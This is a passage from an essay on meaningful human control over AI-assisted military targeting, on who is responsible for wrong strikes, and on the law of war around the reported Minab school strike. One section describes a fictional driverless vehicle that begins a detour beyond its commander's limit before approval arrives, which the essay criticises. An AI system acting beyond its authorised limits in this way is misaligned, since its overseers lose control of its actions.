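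*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing held by the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. The witnesses looked beyond weapons that choose their own targets. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a compressed kill chain makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

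Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to ask less about how autonomous a system is and more about how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He pointed out that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can produce a very different output. That makes a reviewer's past experience with the system a weaker guide to the next case.

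Defenders of these systems reply that speed gives people more time to think. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarises their case that AI can improve awareness of the battlefield, reduce mental load and speed up responses. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" people could hand technical detail to software and spend more time on matters such as complying with the law of war. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because analysts reportedly spent nearly all their time gathering data before Maven, and software could free much of that time.

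Whether reviewers get that time depends on how many targets commanders ask for. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to gather the material on a target and 10 to judge it, and software cuts the gathering to 4 minutes (these figures are also invented). If the number of targets stays the same, the analyst has 66 minutes to judge each one. With five times as many targets, the analyst has 10 minutes for each, as before, and with ten times as many, only 3. The defenders are right if the number of targets stays the same, but armed forces have mostly advertised these systems by how many targets they can process. CIGI warns that people deliberate less when success comes to mean speed and scale.

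Shereshevsky raises a further objection that would apply even if reviewers caught every error. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. If software finds 50 lawful targets a day where people found 100 a year, that practical limit largely disappears, and a reviewer who checks only whether each target is lawful will not restore it.

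### What would a reviewer need?

A reviewer needs enough time for the longest check that a doubtful target may require. An average of 14 minutes is not enough if that check takes 30 and the next target is already waiting.

The time is wasted unless the reviewer also has evidence from outside the record under review. For a building, this might be a recent picture and a public directory. For the truck by the river, it would have been the drone footage from before and after the four-minute gap.

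Reviewers must also be able to refuse a target, or send it back, without proving that it is wrong. Formal permission may not be enough, because an analyst whose superiors count approvals per shift has a reason to approve. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and the criteria for evaluating staff determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or as a source of delay.

Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. The participants in the drone game never did, and they kept deferring to a robot that was answering at random. In the invented stream of 1,000 nominations with 20 errors, someone who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time and could easily feel like a good judge of targets. This feedback also has to come from outside the network that produced the target. The analyst who agreed that the truck was a rocket launcher received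 a report that the launcher had been destroyed, which repeated the original mistake.

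## Where in the network can human control sit?

Giving reviewers more time and better evidence would help them catch errors, but it doesn't settle which decisions people must make themselves. Since 2013, most of the debate on that question has used the phrase "meaningful human control". This disputed standard requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to be truly their decision. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks pressing a button is enough. Participants disagree about whether control belongs with the person who approves an attack, with the whole staff that plans it, in the design of the software or in the commander's orders, and some doubt that people can have such control at all.

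With one more detail, the strike on the truck by the river is a useful test of these views. The fusion program merged the launcher and the pipe truck into one track because its engineers had set it to continue a track across any gap shorter than five minutes. They chose five minutes after tests on open roads, where a vehicle that disappears behind a hill is nearly always the one that reappears. The officer who approved the strike saw nothing on the screen about the four-minute gap in the track.

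### At each attack

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes the group's view that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising human control in any substantive sense. According to Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, definitions of the standard usually require operators to be trained, to know enough about the target, the system and the surroundings to make a conscious decision, and to be able to intervene in time. They also require the system to be predictable and tested.

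A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles cannot decide about each missile in this way. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject a single rule for every weapon, which they expect to be either too loose or too strict. They start from the view that control should act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone to account, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, decides about people's lives and property. They then adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and propose where a treaty should allow each level.

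| Level | Who does what | Where the proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned attacks on mapped military targets; some unplanned attacks, if a person confirms that no civilians are present |
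| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person can override it | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles, as with Israel's Iron Dome |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets within goals set beforehand | Nowhere |

States would have to agree on each exception to the first two levels. Whether they should grant one would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it behaves. A weapon that loiters, learns or works in a swarm is harder to predict, so it would need more human control.

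These levels describe who makes the final choice but not what that person knows. The strike on the truck was at level 2, since the software ranked three targets and the officer chose one, so it would have needed no exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that their treaty would also require designers to explain clearly to operators how the machine processed its data and why it suggests an action. With that explanation, the officer would probably have learned of the gap. This is a good reply, but it makes the officer's control at the moment of attack depend on what engineers did months or years before.

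### Across the whole targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who wrote the Red Cross post, doubts that the person who releases a weapon ever had the kind of control the debate assumes. The post follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommended weapon. The pilot then flies to within range and probably never sees the compound. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

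Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners and concludes that control is spread over many people at many points. Ekelhof puts the share of targeting that intelligence staff perform at roughly 85 to 90 per cent, and officers may select and approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof therefore argues that the right question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. On this view, the debate should cover autonomous targeting, including the software that intelligence staff use, as well as autonomous weapons. Such software could increase human control by helping staff understand the situation better, though Ekelhof warns that careless use could lead to an unacceptable loss of control.

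This is a convincing description of how air forces work, but it doesn't show that this is good enough. One could accept that the F-16 pilot has little control and conclude that the pilot should have more. The strike on the school in Minab also involved many people, and together they left a ten-year-old label in place.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to a related position, which they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They argue that planning helps little when a target appears unexpectedly, and that it is a poor safeguard if a weapon then acts by itself among civilians. The objection is weaker against Ekelhof, whose research the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned, because Ekelhof doesn't place all the control in the planning stage. When a target is unexpected, the people involved and their tasks change,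 but the work is still divided among them. A pilot sent to such a target may receive too little information to know what kind of target it is.

### In the design of the system

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of when people are responsible for what they do. In this theory, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces, for example, may see a stranger in need across the street but be unable to go and help, because the process that governs their movements doesn't respond to the reason to help. The paper extends this theory to processes that include machines and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

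The first is **tracking**, which means that the system must respond to the moral reasons people have in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To test this, one asks what the system would do if the facts were different, for example whether it would report children at the target if, and only if, they were there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

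The fusion program fails this test in the village because it labelled the truck full of pipe "launcher", the same label it would have given the launcher had it come from there. Even a correct label would have been correct only by luck, whether or not the officer approved it.

The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. That person need not be the one at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots who depend on an automatic collision-avoidance system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. Its designers have a duty to make that check possible, and responsibility can trace back to them if they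 don't.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes meaningful human control from control in engineering. Engineers usually look for a causal link, such as a steering wheel that turns the wheels. Meaningful human control depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour changes when people's reasons and goals change, so a system can be under control while nobody is intervening in it.

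Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points to a gap in the theory. Reasons do not always favour one action over all others, and it is often unclear whose reasons should count. The five-minute setting is an example. A shorter limit would make the program lose real launchers, whose rockets could kill people at the bridge, while a longer one would make it confuse more vehicles. Sensible people who agreed on all the facts could still choose two minutes or five, and the tracking condition does not determine which choice the engineers should follow.

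Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly concede this, accepting that people with different values may disagree about whether a system meets the condition, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. The objection also has limited force in the truck case, because although people could reasonably disagree about the length of the limit, nobody would have a good reason to hide the gap from the officer.

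A more practical problem is that the theory requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, which means testing it in many situations that have not yet happened. The engineers tested their program only on open roads.

### In the commander's orders

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace control with command. They take meaningful human control to mean that an operator directly oversees a machine and can step in. In war, they argue, this requires a constant data link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed for which armies buy autonomous machines. Western armies already use a different approach, mission command, with subordinates who are out of reach. The commander states the mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and the subordinate decides how to carry it out.

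They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden under trees. The orders are to put concealment before speed, to report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down by itself, which adds 2 or 3 per cent to the journey time. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends the commander a request, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle starts the detour without approval. The commander approves it partway through.

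Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, the machine's equivalent of a good soldier using initiative. But the vehicle exceeded its limit before anyone approved, and the approval came while there was still time to call it back. If a machine launched a rocket this way, approval might come only after the rocket had landed, too late to prevent the strike. They would probably reply that a commander can set firmer limits for a weapon than for an ambulance, and that their proposal lets machines act only in ways the army has tested and certified. That may be right, but they say the approach suits all military AI without working through an example of an attack.

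They acknowledge other difficulties. A machine cannot trust its commander the way a soldier can, though the commander can develop confidence in the machine. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that people and machines share an understanding of a mission, or even how to measure the machine's understanding. A machine may also divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. The commander's intention would then be translated several times, and in a network with a separate program for each step, people might not notice where its meaning had changed.

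Their complaint about constant supervision also does not apply to some of the views they want to replace. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, do not require anyone to watch a machine continuously.

An earlier version of the idea may suit a fusion program better. Hepworth and colleagues credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives". She modelled these on the documents in which patients state beforehand which medical treatment they would accept. A commander would approve a set of well-defined actions for situations that might arise. For example, a directive could bar every program from carrying a hostile label across a gap in a built-up area. This would leave a machine much less to interpret than a general statement of the commander's intent would.

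### Does the approval mean anything?

The sceptics mostly agree that people should control attacks. They doubt that people do so now, or that they can if armed forces keep giving more of the work to machines.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied air defence, which others often cite as proof that automation and human control are compatible. They catalogued 28 systems and examined failures in detail, including Iran Air Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of two more airliners, in 2014 and 2020. As machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it, a role that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". The accidents led to some changes in practice, but governments did not ask whether they should keep adding automation. Bode and Watts argue that a low standard of control has thus become normal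 without anyone announcing it, and that it now undercuts the higher standard diplomats are trying to write into law.

The accidents alone cannot prove this, because studying failures doesn't show how often crews kept control. In 2003, by one account, the officers of another Patriot battery checked a second F/A-18's flight data and held fire. Bode and Watts can fairly answer that a standard nobody states has to be inferred from practice, but the inference is stronger for air defence, where crews have seconds to decide, than for attacks on buildings.

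Bode and Watts say an operator must understand how the system makes its decisions, including known weaknesses such as errors in classifying tracks. The operator must also know enough about the situation and be able to question the machine's choice and stop the attack. They regard this contact between person and machine at the moment of use as decisive, more so than anything that happens during research and development.

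Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, goes further and questions whether the person's decision can be separated from the machine's. Bode uses "distributed agency" to mean a capacity to decide and act that arises from people and machines working together. It lies on a spectrum, with more room for human judgment at one end and more for the machine's output at the other. In a network, many pairings of people and machines feed into one another. If each leans slightly towards the machine, the network as a whole may leave very little room for human judgment. Bode wants armed forces to map where each of their practices lies on the spectrum, decide which are unacceptable, and write guidelines.

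Bode insists that particular people must exercise control and remain able to use their judgment, even if agency belongs to the combination. But Bode also suggests that a bias towards the machine may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets, which fits the truck case badly. Merging the two tracks was data processing, and it determined which vehicle the rocket hit.

Schwarz uses the same theory of guidance control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but is much more pessimistic. They treat the machine as part of the process by which a person acts, while Schwarz thinks the machine makes it harder for that process to be the person's own. People working with fast computer systems tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence. They often cannot follow how a learning system reached its result, and they have little time to try.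 The system also favours speed and efficiency, which shapes what they think a good decision is. On this view, the operator is part of the system rather than a controller outside it. Schwarz adds that a person can show mercy to an enemy whom it would be lawful to kill, and that no program can do this in a person's place.

The experiments on reviewers support only part of this, because some participants distrusted the machine. Schwarz's point about the wider system is stronger, because even an officer who distrusts the software has to choose from what it displays.

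### Davidovic's case against agents in data fusion

Davidovic makes a narrower claim than Schwarz, about agents built on large language models that fuse data for lethal attacks. People want human judgment in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. Davidovic proposes a minimum that would serve any of these reasons, which is that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. The main explanations for a strike are the intention behind the mission and the data about the target. An agent that fuses the data interprets both, so the minimum is not met.

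These agents interpret data, decide when to ask a person for help, break a goal into smaller goals, reorder them, and draw on a memory that keeps changing. An agent might raise its estimate of the threat in a quiet area because similar radar readings once preceded an ambush. Someone checking later would struggle to tell whether the higher estimate reflected useful information or a mistake.

Davidovic expects three replies:

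- **People designed and tested the agent.** Davidovic agrees that this is human judgment, but thinks it is too remote. The agent reshapes its goals as the situation changes, so neither the developer's intention nor the commander's would explain the result.
- **People can oversee it.** The agent makes too many decisions, too quickly, for a person to follow them. The overseer would need a second agent, and would then be judging whether the software was working properly and not whether the vehicle was a launcher.
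- **A person makes the final decision.** Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone like the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge. To explain why an innocent person ended up in court, one would point to what the police officer left out, not to the signature.

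The analogy is persuasive about the approving officer, but it also reveals a difficulty, because the police officer is human. When an analyst makes a poor choice about what to pass on to a commander, a human judgment still explains the result. If the fusion program in the truck case follows a fixed rule, the engineers' decision about five minutes likewise helps explain why the truck burned. That decision was a bad one for a village, but a person made it and another person could have found and changed it.

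Suppose instead that an agent had merged the tracks because a similar gap the day before had turned out to be harmless. No engineer would have set a limit of five minutes or any other length. Davidovic's argument is strongest in this case, and it supports distinguishing agents from older fusion software, even if both produce the same line on the officer's screen.

Something might still be done about this. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic, and recommends relying less on human judgment as the main safeguard and more on testing, guardrails and parts of the agent's controlling software that no language model interprets. For example, a fixed rule could remove the label from any vehicle after a gap in a village. People would then have decided in advance how the system must handle at least that situation, so the explanation would again include some human judgment. Davidovic also leaves open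 how far removed from a strike a human decision can be before it stops counting.

### What would each view have required for the truck?

| Where control sits | Who had to act | When | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each attack | The approving officer | Just before launch | Know about the gap, and ask for another look at the truck |
| Across the process | Staff officers, then the track operator and analyst | From planning until launch | Give someone the job of identifying a vehicle again after a gap, and make sure it happens |
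| In the design | Engineers, testers and at least one person who answers for the program | Before the army uses it | Test it in villages, and make the label depend on which vehicle comes out |
| In command | The commander | In the orders for the operation | Forbid the program to carry a label across a gap near houses without reporting it |
| At the point of use, as Bode and Watts demand | The army's trainers and the track operator | In training, and again during the strike | Learn that the program confuses vehicles after gaps, and have time to question it |
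| Outside any agent, as Davidovic demands | Whoever decides which software to use | Before the operation | Keep language-model agents out of the fusion step |

Schwarz gives no requirement that the officer could have met at that speed. The measure in the last row would not have saved the driver either, because a fixed rule can merge two vehicles into one as easily as an agent can. Any of the other measures could have prevented the strike, but they depend on one another. The officer cannot ask about a gap that the display doesn't show, and the commander will not write an order about gaps unless someone has explained that the program handles them poorly.

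### Where the disagreement really lies

Article 36 says that human control requires a person to approve each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree in most cases but accept a power of veto for some defensive weapons. Ekelhof, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Hepworth and colleagues don't think control depends on approving each attack. The truck example shows that approval isn't sufficient, which nobody in this debate denies, but it doesn't show that approval is unnecessary. The person approving an attack can use facts that no one had when the engineers wrote the program or the commander gave the orders, provided those facts appear on the screen.

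Whether a human must decide before another human is killed is also a moral question, which error rates cannot settle. If one must, a program that made half as many mistakes as a person would still be unacceptable on its own, though someone who wants human judgment only for safety would accept it.

Ekelhof thinks many partial controls can add up to human control if the organisation makes sure they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that at least one person must understand the system, so twenty people who each understand only their own step would not be enough. Bode fears that the controls together may involve less human judgment than any one of them seems to.

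In the truck case, the analyst controlled the first identification, the operator controlled the watching and the officer controlled the approval, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the identification still applied after the gap. Partial controls amount to control over the whole decision only if someone is also responsible for what passes between them. This supports a version of Ekelhof's view in which the organisation assigns each transfer to a named person with the power to reopen a decision someone else has made.

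Supporters of control through design and command say people can exercise it in advance, while Bode and Watts think control at the moment of use matters most. Amoroso and Tamburrini take a middle position, relaxing the rules for planned attacks on mapped targets because people have already made the decision, but not for most targets that appear unexpectedly.

People can control in advance the kinds of situations they can foresee. Drones lose sight of vehicles all the time, so the engineers could have decided what their program should do when that happens in a village, even though they could not have known about this particular truck. A rule made beforehand can deal with a particular truck only by specifying when a person has to look again. If the program had removed the label "launcher" after four minutes without a view, the track would have come out of the village as an unidentified truck,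 and an analyst would have had to look at the load.

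## Can any one person be held responsible?

If an officer were assigned to recheck a label after every gap in a track, it would be fairly clear whom to question about the burnt truck. Most networks have no such officer, so after a wrong strike investigators must divide the blame among dozens of people who each did a small part. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do this fairly. Courts face a narrower problem, because they can convict a person only of an existing offence, and only for what that person did and knew.

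### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can be unfair to a leader who had no way of knowing and it excuses the subordinates who did know. He also rejected blaming everyone in the organisation, because that treats the person who objected the same as the person who ignored the objection. He preferred to judge each official by what that official did, knew and could have done differently, and argued that one person's share of responsibility does not shrink because others were also at fault.

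In the truck case, this method assigns much of the blame to the engineers, who tested their program only on open roads and gave the officer no sign of the gap. It assigns smaller faults to the operator and the analyst. None of these faults seems as serious as the driver's death, but that doesn't mean nobody was responsible.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to answer but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, arguing that neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so neither has the control that fair blame requires. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007, imagining an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers had warned that it might make unexpected choices, its commander could not foresee this one, and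 punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, because people chose to deploy the system. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons can be divided along the chain of command, as it already is for soldiers. A commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. This is a good reply to Sparrow, but it works less well in a network. The officer who approved the strike on the truck had not chosen the fusion software and did not know its weakness. The software was probably chosen years earlier by people in a purchasing office.

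The wrong person can also be blamed. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

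The Gettysburg's captain partly fits the pattern. Investigators blamed him most heavily for a shootdown in which a fault common to the whole fleet played a part, but they also had evidence that he had decided badly. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy found nobody culpable.

### Who has to verify a target?

The main legal duty is in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take every feasible step to confirm that the target is military. According to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, the United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

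Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that "feasible" usually means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A force therefore does not have to do everything possible, and may weigh the lives a check could save against the time, staff and risk involved. A half-hour check could be too much to expect of a battery under fire, but not of planners whose target is a fixed building on an old list. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to verify.

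Commanders cannot inspect every target in person. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty, which accepts that commanders will rely on information from others but holds them no less responsible. They must ask for more information "even if there is only slight doubt", and someone must seriously check its accuracy. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, wants commanders to ask how certain the analyst is and what else could explain the evidence. But a rule that depends on doubt is weak when a commander sees a wrong label on a screen, because the commander may have no doubts about it.

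It is less clear whether the duty to verify also binds analysts and data managers. Wolf divides targeting with decision-support software into stages. Someone decides which kinds of person or object are lawful targets, chooses a method for recognising them, and selects the features that will count. People and software then classify each candidate and locate it. Wolf argues that because a mistake at any stage can kill civilians, the duty applies at every stage, including those far from the operator. That would cover the choice of a cut-off score. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, likewise describes target selection as a gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates rather than a single choice.

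In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that planners who set up a targeting platform to run on outdated data have already failed to take feasible precautions. Planners can choose which datasets the platform uses and have it flag old ones.

The wording of Article 57 partly supports a narrower view. When Switzerland ratified the treaty, it declared that these duties bound only commanders at battalion level or above, though it later withdrew the declaration. An analyst who builds a target folder is helping to plan an attack in the ordinary sense, but a clerk who leaves a database entry uncorrected years before a war is not obviously planning one. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, reads the treaty's broader duty of "constant care" as covering everyone involved in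 attacks, but even that reading may not include the clerk.

Responsibility for faulty target data probably extends to the superiors of the clerks who handle it. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. On that view, a commander who relies on a database that nobody maintains is at fault even if no single clerk is.

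### Why is a mistake rarely a war crime?

A person can break the duty to verify without committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, does not make it a crime to fail to take precautions. Rona, who helped draft the court's definitions of crimes, says in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that the drafters left it out because they thought the standard was too vague to punish people for.

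A prosecutor would have to prove that someone intentionally directed an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to carry out the act, known the relevant facts, and either meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A planner who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks lacks the required knowledge, however careless the belief.

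Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which lies between carelessness and intent, is enough for guilt. A reckless planner sees a risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent planner fails to notice a risk that a careful one would have seen. Kumar collects the authorities for treating recklessness as enough. The Yugoslav tribunal held in the Galić case in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully", and the Red Cross's study of customary law takes the same view. But the tribunal was interpreting the word "wilful" in Additional Protocol I. Judges at the International Criminal Court held in the Bemba case in 2009 that Article 30 of that court's statute, which they have to apply, excludes recklessness. American military lawyers also generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately. Whether a reckless planner is guilty could therefore depend on which court hears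 the case.

The rules on joint crimes don't solve the problem of many hands either. Under the Rome Statute, a person can be held responsible for committing a crime with others, helping someone else commit one, or contributing to a crime by a group. A helper must act for the purpose of making the crime easier, and a contributor must at least know that the group intends it. These rules allow a court to add together what several people did, for instance when one supplies coordinates and another fires, but not what they knew. If an analyst knows that a building is a school and an officer elsewhere knows that a missile is about to hit it, neither has knowingly attacked a school.

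Command responsibility looks more promising, but it still requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Article 28 makes a military commander liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Just Security's analysis of Minab gives a stricter test, that the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but Article 28 uses that test for civilian superiors. Even the easier test for military commanders would not help much here. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, the commander had no crime to prevent, and being careless about the mistake is not enough for liability.

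Additional Protocol I is broader on this point. Article 86, quoted in the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, covers superiors who had information about a subordinate's "breach" and did not take feasible steps to stop it. A failure to verify a target is a breach even when it is not a crime. But the article refers to "penal or disciplinary responsibility", so a state can satisfy it with a reprimand.

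The committee on the NATO campaign applied this kind of reasoning to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility because others had given them the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six other employees. Each step is fair to the people concerned, but an army that takes its targets from another agency could use the same reasoning to excuse almost anyone.

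### The legal arguments about Minab

Most published analyses conclude that the strike on the school in Minab broke the duty to verify. Boothby, a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal services, is more cautious and lists questions for the inquiry, but points out that the long military build-up gave planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets with care. Boothby also thinks Iran broke its own duty by having a school so close to a base, though that would not release the attacker from its duty to verify. More than 100 American international law experts said in a joint statement on 2 April that the strike was probably unlawful and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

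Whether anyone was reckless depends on what they knew. Just Security argued in March that a war crimes case was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school, but acknowledged that evidence of a specific warning to commanders could change this. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed were repeated alerts in the Pentagon's own target-development platform for staff to re-verify old data, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

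If commanders did bypass the alerts, the case moves from negligence towards recklessness. How far it moves depends on whether the alerts were about this building or only about old records in general. At the invented error rate of one wrong record in 500, a commander who approves 1,000 such targets has about an 86 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong place (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰), but the chance for any given target is only 0.2 per cent. The commander can therefore expect the campaign to include a terrible mistake without having reason to suspect any particular strike. Criminal law usually judges one attack at a time, so a court may consider only the small risk in a single strike and miss the large risk the commander accepted across the campaign.

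The Asser Institute analysis goes further than the others. It says the failure to verify was so plain, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not intend the attack on civilians or accept the risk of one. That is too strong. Anyone who looked would have seen the painted walls and the playground, which suggests that nobody looked. The reported decision to bypass the alerts is better evidence, because it would show that someone knew of a risk and chose speed.

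Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit. If an officer learned that children were in the building while the later missiles could still be diverted, that officer would have had the knowledge the planners lacked. No public evidence shows that this happened.

The International Criminal Court could not try the case because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Rona thinks a prosecution may be possible under the American War Crimes Act, which makes it a crime to violate certain articles of the 1907 Hague rules on land warfare. One of these articles requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. It does not mention schools, but Rona argues that it should cover them, especially in an Islamic republic. A defence lawyer would dispute this and deny that the article makes an honest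 mistake a crime. Just Security doubts that the Act applies because it excludes collateral damage, but that exclusion belongs to a part of the Act about civil wars and similar conflicts.

Rona expects no prosecution under the present administration, but a later one could bring charges because the Act sets no time limit for war crimes that cause death. It would more likely charge the people who set the policies than whoever launched the missile, since subordinates are liable for following orders only if they knew the orders were unlawful or if the orders were obviously unlawful.

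### Would dereliction of duty fit better?

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. The prosecutor would not need to prove that the accused meant to hit a school, or even knew the school was there. An officer whose job was to check the record against new imagery could be guilty if they skipped the check.

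A dereliction charge fits the actual fault much better than a murder charge would. It also works fairly well for the problem of many hands, because a court can try each person for their own neglect without first deciding who caused the deaths. But the offence sounds minor compared with the result, since even wilful dereliction that causes a death carries at most two years in prison.

The charge also applies only to people in uniform, so a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or a contractor who set up the software could not face it. It also requires a definite duty. In July Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedure analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedure others must then follow to review those concerns. If no procedure required anyone to act on the 2019 analyst's note, it would be hard to convict anyone for failing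 to do so. An organisation can thus protect its members from this charge by leaving their duties vague. There is also a danger that it gives one junior person a clear duty to check everything but too little time to do it, which would create a new moral crumple zone.

A prosecutor would also need to know what each person saw. In the Asser Institute piece, Bo warns that AI targeting systems can be hard to explain and trace, and recommends better logs of decisions. Ling, a former technical sergeant in the US drone programme, asks in *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare* (2024) whether reliance on AI in such large networks could make war crimes impossible to investigate.

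The Pentagon chose to investigate Minab through an administrative inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general from outside the chain of command. Such an inquiry finds facts and makes recommendations but cannot convict anyone, and Kumar doubts that this one will consider war crimes. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, may not investigate major incidents like this one, officials told The Intercept (2026). President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The Pentagon does not appear to have announced charges or discipline against anyone.

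### Who was punished after earlier mistakes?

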